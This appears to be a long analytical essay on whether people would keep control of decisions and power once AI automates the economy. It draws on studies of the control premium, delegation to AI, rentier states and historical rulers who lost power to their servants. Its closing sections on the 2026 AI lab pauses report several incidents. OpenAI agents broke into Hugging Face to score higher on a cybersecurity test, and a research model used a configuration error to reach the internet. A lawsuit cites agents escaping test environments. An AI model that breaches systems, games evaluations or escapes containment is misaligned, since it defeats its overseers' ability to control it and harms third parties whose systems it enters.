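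Judging the motives of dead rulers is a bigger difficulty. In Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Why Nations Fight*, the 2010 book that presents the same data, Eric Moody of the US Air Force Academy doubted that anyone could work out leaders' motives from secondary sources centuries after their deaths. He also questioned Lebow's decision not to use tests of statistical significance. Lebow's defence is that he included every war of the relevant kind, so he wasn't generalising from a sample. That is a fair reply about chance, but it doesn't address mistakes in judging motives. Leaders often gave several reasons for a war, and a historian who expects to find wounded pride will tend to favour it over the others.

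Lebow says that wars of revenge were almost always attempts to recover territory lost in an earlier war, so the 11 cases of revenge give little support to the idea that countries often go to war simply to make an enemy suffer, as country A wanted to do in one version of the bargaining example. He also acknowledges that his method makes security look less important than it was, because he asked only why the initiators fought. The countries they attacked were certainly worried about their security.

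He left out all civil wars, as well as more than 50 of the roughly 150 interstate wars since 1648 because no great or rising power took part in them. Great powers may care more about rank than other states do. He also studied no disputes that ended peacefully. If standing was at stake in two-thirds of those as well, it would do little to explain which disputes lead to war. A motive alone can't explain why two governments missed a peaceful deal that both would have preferred, which is the question behind Fearon's bargaining model.

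### Leaders who expect to win

*Why Nations Still Fight* (Lebow, 2025) uses a new list of 88 wars and interventions since 1945. Very few had an identifiable economic motive, and it was the main motive in even fewer. Many did economic harm to the country that used force, because they were expensive and cut it off from markets, technology and capital. If leaders accepted those losses when their countries still needed foreign trade, they would have even less reason to hold back once automated factories at home could make almost everything.

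Lebow finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the cases. Leaders misjudged an enemy's strength or resolve, or planned only for the opening stage and had no plan if it failed. His examples include Argentina's invasion of the Falklands and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In his earlier data, the countries that started wars since 1648 won only about half of them and achieved their political aims in about a quarter.

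In Fearon's model, a government can make such a mistake because its opponent has reasons to hide the truth. Lebow thinks the truth was often available but leaders ignored it. A leader who feels that he must act finds it painful to think about how badly things could go, so he looks for encouragement and stops listening to warnings. Someone seeking honour has a further reason to ignore risks, because doing something safe brings little honour.

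Davidson hopes that truthful AI advisers would protect leaders from mistakes. Such advisers could prevent many wars if wars happen because governments lack information, but they may not help much if the cause is that leaders don't want to hear it. An AI adviser might still do some good by being harder to intimidate than a general who hopes for promotion, provided that the leader couldn't replace it with a more agreeable one.

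Miscalculation is easy to find in hindsight, since almost any war that goes badly looks like a mistake. The 88 cases also leave out leaders who backed down because they misjudged a rival, and Lebow acknowledges that an exaggerated fear of an opponent can keep the peace. The three-quarters figure therefore describes only the wars that happened and doesn't show that better judgment would have prevented that share of them.

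### Does war still bring standing?

Lebow thinks war has stopped being a good way for states to gain rank. For centuries, a country won recognition as a great power mainly by defeating another one, as Japan did by beating Russia in 1905. But the United States lost standing by invading Iraq in 2003, even though the invasion succeeded militarily. Lebow pointed out that Canada, Japan, Brazil and the Scandinavian countries claimed respect for their wealth and for how they used it to help their own citizens and poorer countries. He expected wars among great and rising powers to become much rarer as others followed their example.

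In 2010 Lebow was reasonably confident that war between states was declining, but he is less hopeful now. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the war in Gaza, he says that the pessimists may prove right if these wars begin a more violent decade. He writes that the great powers were among the first to learn that war is bad for business but have been among the last to learn that it no longer brings prestige. By his count, the United States has used force most often since 1945, followed by Russia. Even if he is right that victory no longer brings respect, leaders who still believe it does can start wars to gain standing.

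Full automation might weaken some of the peaceful ways countries gain status. If every country were rich, none would stand out for its wealth, and foreign aid would impress nobody if its recipients already had what they needed. Countries could still compete in science, sport, art and space exploration. They could also compete over the size of their robot armies, which would remain a measure of relative power however rich everyone was.

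A war between machines might not bring any glory. Lebow argues that honour comes from facing danger, sometimes without any hope of success. In November 1918, Ludendorff and Tirpitz wanted a last battle on German soil for the sake of the country's honour, although they expected to lose. A president who sends robots to fight from a safe distance faces no such danger, so other countries might not respect her any more for winning.

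But rulers stopped facing the danger themselves long ago. Louis XIV and Frederick the Great led armies in person, and Napoleon was the last major ruler who appeared regularly on the battlefield. Wars for standing remained common throughout the following century, as national pride replaced the glory of the king. If people could take pride in battles their rulers stayed away from, they might also learn to take pride in battles fought by machines while engineers watch on a screen.

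### Offering money for something sacred

Religion, homeland and ancestral rights can be harder to bargain over than rank. Psychologists call something a sacred value when people refuse in principle to trade it for material benefits, however large. A parent who would never sell a child, for example, would be insulted by an offer at any price.

In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues ran experiments to test whether this applies to political conflicts. They asked about 600 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students each to consider an imaginary peace deal that required their own side to give up something important. For settlers this was land, and for refugees it was the right to return to homes their families had left in what is now Israel.

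Each participant saw one of three versions of the deal, chosen at random. The first offered only peace in exchange for the concession. The second added a material benefit, such as a large amount of money. In the third, the other side also gave up something it held sacred, but the participant received no material benefit. For example, a settler might read that the Palestinians would renounce the right of return.

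The added money made the deal less acceptable to people who regarded the issue as sacred, though an economist would expect the opposite because it left their side better off than the basic version did. They reacted with more anger and disgust and were readier to support violence against the deal. They were least hostile when the other side made a painful concession of its own. The money didn't have this effect on people who thought they could bargain over the land or the right.

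The participants were reacting to imaginary deals in one very bitter conflict, and they weren't negotiators who would have to live with the result of refusing. People also sometimes come to accept an exchange they once called unthinkable, especially if leaders find a respectable way to describe it. For example, payments to a victim's kin ended some blood feuds. The experiments don't show how often people change their minds in this way or how long it takes.

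They do make it less likely that abundance would settle such conflicts by letting one side buy off the other. A richer country could offer a larger payment, but people who hold a sacred value may only find it more insulting. Apologizing or giving up a cherished claim could work better, and a government doesn't need to be rich to offer either. But its citizens would have to allow the offer, and they may hold their claim just as sacred as their opponents hold theirs.

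## Do people keep decisions that a machine would make better?

People seem willing to let someone else decide for them if they gain enough by it, whereas someone who holds land sacred may refuse to sell it at any price. Economists have tried to measure how much a person gives up to make a decision instead of delegating it, an amount they call the control premium. If the premium is large, a machine has to outperform people by a wide margin before they hand a decision over to it.

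The value people place on control itself is hard to observe because they also have other reasons to keep decisions. A restaurant owner who won't let her chef write the menu may enjoy being in charge, or she may think he has bad taste. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate these motives.

### Putting a price on deciding

The experiment, at the University of Zurich, paired a "principal" with an "agent". Whoever held the right to decide chose between two projects, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent. The decider also chose an effort level, which set the project's percentage chance of success. Higher effort cost more, and only the decider paid for it.

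The principal began with the right to decide. Her willingness to give it up would have depended on how hard she expected the agent to try, so Bartling and colleagues had her name the lowest effort at which she would let him decide. If the agent had chosen at least that much effort, he decided, and otherwise she did. At exactly that level, she should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it.

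In one of the games, a successful project paid the principal 220 points if it was her preferred project and 190 if it was the agent's. A failed project paid her 100. Suppose she would choose an effort of 50 herself, at a cost of 25 points, and would delegate only if the agent chose an effort of at least 40. If she keeps the decision, she has an even chance of 195 or 75 points. If she delegates to an agent who chooses exactly 40, she has a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100. Her choices imply that she values these two gambles, the control lottery and the delegation lottery, equally.

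Later in the session she saw both lotteries again, mixed in with others, and nothing on the screen mentioned agents or delegation. For each one she stated the smallest sure payment she would accept in its place, which economists call its certainty equivalent. If she cared only about the payoffs, the two amounts should have matched. If she now valued the delegation lottery more, the right to decide must have made up the difference earlier:

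certainty equivalent of the control lottery + intrinsic value of the decision right = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery.

If she would accept 140 points in place of the control lottery and 160 in place of the delegation lottery, deciding for herself was worth 20 points to her. The method accounts for her attitude to risk and her feelings about the other player's earnings, since these affect her choices in both parts of the experiment.

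The 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more on average. This premium was positive for about 83% of them and negative for 16%, which suggests that the second group would have paid to avoid deciding. When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the premium roughly doubled too, so it stayed about the same as a percentage. This is evidence against the idea that people pay a small fixed sum for the pleasure of deciding and would ignore that pleasure when a lot was at stake. But even the doubled stakes were modest, as participants earned about $80 for a session of two to three hours.

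The 16.7% is based on what the lotteries were worth to the participants. The delegation lotteries' average winnings were only 7.1% higher, so the sacrifice looks less than half as large in expected money.

People did not seem to be paying merely to be involved. When Bartling and colleagues let principals pay to roll the dice that settled the outcomes, 91% would pay nothing. So a person kept "in the loop" of an automated system may not feel that she is deciding anything if her only job is to press a button after the machine has chosen.

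The premium was also higher when the two players' interests aligned than when they conflicted. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people are more comfortable making a choice that also helps someone else. If so, people may still want to decide for themselves when an AI system shares their aims. They may be much more willing to hand over unpleasant choices. In an earlier experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher, some people delegated the choice between a fair and an unfair division of money even though nobody could punish them for it. A manager might likewise be glad to let software choose which employees to dismiss.

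There are signs of a control premium outside the laboratory. Bartling and colleagues cite research showing that entrepreneurs accept lower earnings to work for themselves. They also mention the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham, whose planned merger collapsed in 1998 because their top executives couldn't agree on who would decide what. The companies merged two years later, after one of the chief executives retired.

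### Self-reliance or power?

Adam Smith anticipated Leonard, the reader of Alexander's blog who thought that people with everything else would want power. Smith argued in his lectures of the 1760s that a democracy of slaveholders would never abolish slavery, because of their "love of domination and authority". If a love of domination explains the control premium, people might resist machines that tried to take over the government. But people can also value a decision because it is their own, without wanting to rule anyone.

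Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the Zurich experiment in France and Japan with 274 principals, but varied whom the principals faced. Some faced a human agent, as in Zurich. Others faced only a computer program, so keeping the decision neither gave them power over anyone nor protected them from anyone's interference. In another group, the program made the agent's choices but a passive person received the agent's payoff, so principals who kept control were deciding for somebody else. If people want power, they should pay more to keep control in that group than when they face only the program.

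The wish for power had no statistically significant effect, at the 5% level, on the premium people paid to keep a decision. It added about 6 points in France and subtracted about 9 in Japan. The wish to avoid another person's interference also added nothing. People paid about as much when only a program was involved, 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this premium to self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. Across groups, the premium ranged from 13% to 25% of the average value of the two lotteries.

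The participants knew that the program chose its effort at random. The experiment therefore shows that people want to decide even when a program, rather than another person, would decide in their place, but not that they would turn down a machine they knew to be better.

This weakens the claim that love of power will keep humans in charge, because people can satisfy a desire for self-reliance on a small scale. A woman who plans her own garden and chooses her own friends may have all the self-reliance she wants, even if machines set interest rates and command the army. Nothing in the French and Japanese results suggests that she would pay to take those jobs back. She might strongly resist machines taking over her private decisions, in which case AI systems that left people's private lives alone would meet less resistance than ones that interfered with them.

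But power over an anonymous student in a laboratory is weak and brings no recognition, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that people may value power for the status that comes with it. Bottan and colleagues found that people care far more about looking rich than about being rich, which makes that warning more serious. People who compete to become presidents or generals may also differ greatly from the average student. A few such people could keep AI under human control, but most people would not share in that control.

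Ferreira and colleagues also describe an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel in which people paid to avoid interference from others but, again, not for power. If people mainly dislike having another person boss them about, they may object less to a machine than to a human superior.

### Advisers and delegates

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would leave decisions to AI that was better than them at the task. The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player valued the chips differently. One player proposed a swap, the others accepted or refused, and everyone received a bonus based on their gains. AI agents playing one another achieved 59.5% of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 53.7% for groups of people without AI.

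Each participant played three games, with a different kind of help in each. An adviser suggested a move that the player could change. A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. The same AI model provided all three kinds of help, and players could take any turn without it.

When Zhu and colleagues asked participants which AI they would want in future, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Yet only access to the delegate seemed to make groups better off, raising their share of the possible gain by about 8 percentage points. This result is promising but not established, because it was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.033) but not after correction for the study's three comparisons (p = 0.10).

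People seem to have lost the benefit of good advice by changing or ignoring it. Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Players with the coach kept their original answer to another player's offer 96% of the time, even when the AI recommended the opposite. One person who preferred the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

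Zhu and colleagues interpret the preference for advisers as a control premium, but distrust would also explain it, since they deliberately did not tell participants that the AI was better. Each turn lasted 60 seconds, and waiting for the AI took about ten of those, which left less time to consider its advice. Some players may also have given up points to make an even swap because they cared about fairness.

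Using the adviser is a compromise between keeping a decision and giving it away, and it could matter more than the choice between those two. When players requested a proposal from the adviser, they sent it unchanged about 71% of the time. They had formal control over every proposal, but effective control only if they would have noticed and stopped a bad one. Similarly, a government could keep human ministers in office for decades while they approved nearly everything their AI advisers wrote.

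In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. The survey, carried out between April and July 2026, covered 45 tasks, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress, and each person judged nine. People wanted AI to do everything in 15% of the answers and nothing in 16%. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 32% of the answers rejected AI altogether.

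Trust was the best predictor of these preferences. On five-point scales, people who trusted the AI one point more wanted to delegate 0.47 of a point more, after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for other differences. People who worried one point more that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate only 0.08 of a point less. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted to delegate more of it. These are correlations, and people may trust AI with a task because they already want to be rid of it. But if much of the reluctance comes from doubt about the machine's ability, it could fade as machines improve and people get used to them.

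In 8.8% of the written answers about how AI should do a task, people explicitly asked to keep a right of review, a veto or the last word. One respondent wanted an AI to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming". More people probably wanted such control, since many may have taken a veto for granted. All the respondents had used AI before, and most liked it, so the general public may be more cautious.

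People's wishes can change once a machine starts acting for them. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 computer science students use an AI agent for everyday tasks. Some were unhappy that the agent had acted without permission, even if it had done the job well, a reaction Pochampally and colleagues call delegation regret. Emailing a professor troubled them most. Their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 on a five-point scale for that task, although checking a final assignment before submission had higher stakes. Pochampally and colleagues think the students cared most about acts that others would see and that nobody could undo.

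The sample is tiny, but if the pattern holds more widely, it is worrying for human control. A gradual loss of influence would happen mostly through steps that looked reversible and that few outsiders noticed. People might insist on approving an email but never ask to approve the many small changes in how a ministry sorts its applications.

### Giving decisions away too easily

People also follow AI when they have little reason to. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. More than 60% said they had followed it even when the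 advice had serious consequences or was hard to reverse.

Following the advice brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with chatting about hobbies. So participants didn't need evidence that the AI would improve their lives before acting on its advice. However, the study relied on self-reports, and 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed advice. The advice was rarely harmful, and taking sensible advice from a machine isn't a loss of control in itself.

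Some users go further and ask a chatbot to judge for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead users to believe something false, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In some, users asked whether a partner was abusive and accepted the verdict without question. In others, they had the chatbot write their messages to a lover, sent them word for word and came back for the next one. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

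Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of these harms, compared with under 1% for software development. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the risky ones got higher ratings than average, and they seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know what caused the apparent increase, but the kind of people who send in ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. The researchers write that the high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

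In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people say they least want AI to take over emotional life, yet Sharma and colleagues found the most signs of users surrendering their judgment to AI on personal relationships. The two studies cover different people, and anyone who asks a chatbot about a marriage already thinks it might help. Even so, what people say in a survey about keeping control may be a poor guide to what they do when they are upset and a chatbot answers at once.

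People don't follow AI blindly, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and co-authors in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. This is reassuring only if people can tell good reasons from bad. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI's explanations made people rely on it more without making their decisions more accurate, partly because they followed the AI when it was wrong. Having people think before they saw the AI's answer reduced this overreliance, but they found that less convenient.

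### How long would the premium last?

Suppose that an AI system and its user now get equally good results, and that the AI's results then improve by 5% a year relative to hers. She pays a control premium of 16.7%, so she keeps deciding until the AI's results are worth 1.167 times her own. That happens after *t* years, where

1.05ᵗ = 1.167, so *t* = ln 1.167 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 3.2.

She still decides for herself after three years, when the AI is 15.8% better, but has handed the decision over after four, when it is 21.6% better.

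The result depends more on how fast the machine improves than on small differences in the premium. The 29% in the table is the highest French and Japanese figure, converted to the measure that Bartling and colleagues used. The 100% represents a hypothetical person who would give up half of what she could have to make the decision herself.

| Control premium | AI gains 2% a year | AI gains 5% a year | AI gains 20% a year |
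|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | 3.5 years | 1.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 16.7% | 7.8 years | 3.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 29% | 12.7 years | 5.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 100% | 35 years | 14.2 years | 3.8 years |

People would delegate at different times because their premiums differ. Among the Zurich principals, premiums had a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points. If premiums follow a bell curve and the AI gains 5% a year, half of people would delegate within a little over three years, three-quarters within five and nearly everyone within ten.

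The calculation assumes that the premium stays fixed as a percentage, that the user can judge the AI's results, that the AI pursues her aims, and that a figure from student experiments applies to decisions about a business or a life. If she can't judge the results, she may keep the decisions for longer out of distrust, as some of the chip traders did, or give them up sooner, as many people do with a chatbot's advice. Her skill may also decline if she stops practising. If her results get 2% worse each year while the AI's get 5% better, the premium lasts about two years and three months.

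Full automation might make it easier for people to keep decisions about money and possessions, because mistakes would matter less to people who already have plenty. A 16.7% better result is worth having only if a person wants more of what the decision produces. In Trammell's example, where people eventually have enough machine-made goods, going from 1 unit of them to 1.167 raises satisfaction by about 0.57 on a scale that tops out at 10. Going from 10 units to 11.67 raises it by less than 0.0004. A person that rich could manage her own investments badly for the rest of her life and hardly notice the loss.

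Material abundance would not keep people in charge of decisions whose results they always want to improve. However rich a patient is, she wants the surgeon who is most likely to save her life. In a contest, a small disadvantage can mean losing everything, so competition may force people to hand over a decision long before they want to. Some people would still refuse, whatever they stood to gain. A voter who sees voting as a duty may not let a machine vote for her, even if she believes it would choose better.

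The premium could last much longer for someone who decides on behalf of others. In the experiments, a principal who kept the decision paid for it out of her own earnings. A minister who insists on running the hospitals herself gets all the pleasure of deciding, while the patients bear nearly all the harm when she decides worse than the machine would. She might keep control even if the machine were twice as good, unless the patients could remove her. If they could, they would have a reason to vote for a candidate who promised to let the machine decide.

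## Does wanting control secure it?

A minister who insists on running the hospitals herself can do so only while their staff and software follow her orders. If they followed someone else's, her willingness to accept worse results in order to make the decisions herself would not give her control. Kulveit and colleagues expect most people to end up in that position once nobody needs their work. No society has automated everything, but many people in the past have wanted power over an economy or a government that could manage without them.

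### Citizens whose taxes nobody needs

If governments listen to people because they need their taxes, then rentier states, which are funded mainly by oil or other resources, should listen less. The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and earlier forms of government.

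Ross found some support for three explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so its citizens have less reason to demand a say. It can also pay for more soldiers and police. And an oil economy may create few of the factory and office jobs in which people learn to organise and bargain. Full automation could strengthen all three effects, since even an oil state needs people as soldiers, clerks and nurses.

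Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They thought comparisons between countries could mislead, because the monarchies of the Persian Gulf might have stayed monarchies without oil. A comparison could then link oil with monarchy even if oil had not changed any country's government. They therefore followed individual countries over time, some of them back to the nineteenth century, and tested whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and in some tests resources were associated with more democracy.

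Oil could still have done harm if the two kingdoms would otherwise have become republics. Haber and Menaldo tried to allow for this by comparing resource-rich countries with others in the same region. But in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Ross and Jørgen Andersen reanalysed the data and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy after about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the oil fields and began collecting the money themselves.

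The dispute matters less for citizens of an automated economy than it first seems to. If Ross is right, people who live under a dictator when the economy is automated will find it harder to win the right to vote afterwards. Haber and Menaldo's results are more encouraging for people who already have that right. Norway was a long-established democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it still is. But Norway also still needs its people's work and taxes, so its case isn't evidence of what happens to voters the state doesn't need at all. The timing of the change in Ross and Andersen's results also suggests that it matters who collects the income from the machines. A government may depend more on its citizens if that income goes straight to millions of shareholders than if it goes to the treasury.

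Alaska has tried a version of the dividend that many people propose for an automated economy. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, which cut each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled that the dividend was subject to the ordinary budget process, so residents had no guaranteed claim to the full amount. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising to restore the full payment, but the next year the legislature still paid less than the old formula required.

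### Kings and their servants

Citizens of an oil state may never have had much formal control, but kings had plenty, and some still lost effective control to the people who worked for them.

The Merovingian dynasty ruled the Franks, in what is now France, Belgium and western Germany, from the fifth century. The mayor of the palace at first managed the royal household. Over time the mayors also began to hand out land and offices and to lead the army. Several kings inherited the throne as children, so somebody else had to govern. When one king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel went on ruling without a king. His sons later put another Merovingian on the throne, and in 751 one of them, Pippin, deposed him. According to Frankish chroniclers, Pippin first asked the pope whether a man without power should have the title of king, and the pope said he should not.

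Einhard, the biographer of Pippin's son Charlemagne, describes the last Merovingians as figureheads who answered ambassadors as they had been taught. He served the family that took their crown, so he had reason to make them look useless. Court records suggest that the kings lost power more slowly. In 697, when the mayor's family was already dominant, King Childebert III decided a property dispute against the mayor's son.

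Nobody can tell how badly the last Merovingians wanted to govern, but the evidence of ambition is much clearer in Japan. From the late twelfth century a military ruler, the shogun, governed in the emperor's name. The retired emperor Go-Toba tried to take power back by force in 1221. He lost within weeks, and the victors exiled him to a remote island. By then the shogun was a figurehead too, and regents from the Hōjō family ruled on his behalf. A later emperor, Go-Daigo, did regain power in 1333, after one of the regime's leading generals, Ashikaga Takauji, changed sides. Three years later Takauji turned against him as well, and Go-Daigo lost the capital, though he presumably wanted to rule as much as before.

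Japan's emperors kept their title through nearly seven centuries of military rule, partly because each new ruler wanted their blessing. In the same way, elections could continue after voters have lost their influence.

A ruler can also lose power to servants he picked for their loyalty. The sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys from the steppes and trained them as soldiers, called Mamluks, partly because they had no local families or factions to serve. In 1250 a group of Mamluks killed a new sultan who was promoting his own followers over them. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517.

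Other rulers kept their servants in check. In 1661 Louis XIV suspected his finance minister, Nicolas Fouquet, of enriching himself. Fouquet was powerful enough to have fortified his own island. But a rival official, Colbert, went through Fouquet's accounts for the king, and the king's musketeers arrested Fouquet.

### Landowners who kept power

People can keep power even when the economy can do without their work, as landed aristocracies long did. English landowners lived largely on rent while tenants and stewards ran the farms, yet they dominated Parliament and local government for centuries. As late as the 1870s, about 7,000 people owned roughly four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom.

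A steward often knew far more about an estate than its owner did, but he couldn't seize it as Pippin, the mayor of the palace, had seized the throne. Pippin had to deal with one king, whereas a rebellious steward would have had to fight the whole landowning class. The steward ran only one estate, and its owner could inspect the accounts, dismiss him and hire another. If he refused to leave, the owner could take him to court, and the local magistrates were mostly landowners themselves. Landowning families also supplied many of the army's officers, who could buy their commissions until 1871.

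| Superior | Who led the soldiers? | Could the superior check the servant's work? | Could the superior dismiss the servant? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Merovingian kings | The mayor of the palace | Rarely, and not as children | Not safely | The mayor took the crown |
| Japanese emperors | The shogun or his regents | Very little | Only on paper | They kept the title and lost the government |
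| Louis XIV | The king's own officers | Yes, through a rival official | Yes | The minister went to prison |
| English landowners | Officers from similar families | Yes, through the accounts | Yes, with the courts behind them | They kept power for centuries |

Control of the army seems to have mattered most, since a right to dismiss someone is hard to enforce if he commands the soldiers. But these are famous cases with clear outcomes, so we can't tell from them how often servants take over, and most ministers and stewards never tried.

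English landowners are also only a partial exception to the rule that power depends on being needed. They did little farm work, but they sat as magistrates, commanded regiments and made the laws. Their case suggests that a class can keep power without a role in production as long as it holds the posts that enforce its property rights. Rules that reserve jobs such as judge for humans could help people keep power in the same way after automation.

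Police and military posts protect their holders only while nobody else can do the job better. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) mentions the samurai, who were among the best swordsmen in the world but were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles, and lost their place in society within a few years. Human police and soldiers might do no better against an army of machines.

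AI systems also differ from human servants in ways that could help or hurt their masters. Pippin wanted a crown for himself and his sons, and an AI system may have no such ambition. But a servant's ambition can also help a ruler. Louis XIV could use Colbert against Fouquet because Colbert wanted Fouquet's job. If a government's AI auditor and AI treasurer were copies of the same model, they might have no such rivalry, and they could share the same faults.

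### If power follows capital

English landowners drew their power from property, and some people expect property to matter even more after full automation. Today it is surprisingly hard to buy results with money. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and had far more money to invest, but SpaceX has achieved far more. Rich people often can't tell who is talented, and talented people may not want to work for them. With full automation, an owner could copy the best AI engineer as many times as the available computers allowed, and the copies would work on whatever the owner chose. Money would then buy results more directly, and people without money would lose their usual means of overtaking people who have it.

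Carvalho thinks worry about AI escaping human control has distracted from the question of who will control the people who control AI. He describes a scenario he considers extreme and unlikely, in which a few companies and officials end up with almost everything.

In Carvalho's scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. This helps the companies absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics, and then partner with the security services. They would also gain leverage that workers used to have, since a company whose AI runs a country's hospitals and banks could withdraw the AI. Carvalho compares this to a national strike.

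Like Kulveit and colleagues, he expects elites to treat other people worse once they no longer need those people's work. Elites would have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. They might withdraw into isolated palaces and eventually see no reason for other people to exist. People who can't compete with machines may also stop learning difficult skills, which would make them even easier to replace.

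Carvalho's claim that elites would have no reason to pay a basic income is too strong. In the earlier example of an economy that grows from 100 to 10,000, wages originally totaled 60. Replacing them in full would cost the owners 0.6% of the new total, so a little kindness, vanity or fear of riots would be reason enough to pay. But however rich the owners become, they give up just as much control by sharing it. They can pay every citizen a comfortable income and still decide everything, whereas giving citizens a binding vote means they can be outvoted. An elite might therefore be generous with money for generations without ever sharing power.

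Carvalho proposes that competition authorities, which now concentrate on consumers' welfare, should instead limit the accumulation of economic control. He also wants countries other than the United States to build their own AI systems, so that nobody could cut off their access, and he would choose some legislators by lot. Choosing them this way would spread formal control more evenly, but like the Merovingians, these legislators would need some way to check what their advisers told them, and officials who would carry out their orders.

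If humans stayed in control, the people in charge could be owners, executives, officials or engineers. Suppose one company's AI systems run a country's police, power stations and land registry. The shareholders can replace the board, the board can replace the chief executive, and the government can pass laws that bind them all. But an engineer who secretly changed whose instructions the systems follow could make these rights useless. The person in charge would be whoever the systems obeyed over everyone else.

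In 2026 a government could still overrule the owners of AI models. Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI* that in June the United States took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too. Anthropic's shareholders still owned the models but could not sell them during those weeks.

### The pauses of 2026

Carvalho wrote in January 2025 that nobody would deliberately halt AI development, despite the risks. The following year, several people who ran leading AI companies said they wanted to slow down, which tested that prediction.

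OpenAI did so first. In July its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On 18 August the company explained its concerns in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

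A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI gave its account on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but it doesn't claim that a model could never escape. In this incident OpenAI was in a better position than the Merovingians, because it found out what its system was doing and could stop it.

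No incident prompted Anthropic to delay its next model, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He announced the delay on 30 November in an essay that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes at length in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, adds that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

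### Other reasons to pause

Safety was probably not the only consideration at either company. OpenAI's internal safety policy already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. The company was also short of computers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that heavy use of Astra had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training costs less if customers are waiting to use the same machines, though there is no direct evidence that this influenced the decision.

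Politics and the law may have mattered too. On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, when companies were under pressure to answer for how people could abuse their models (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from their test environments. The lawsuit came too late to have caused the pauses, but the company's lawyers could have expected one, and carrying on after a known escape would have been hard to defend in court.

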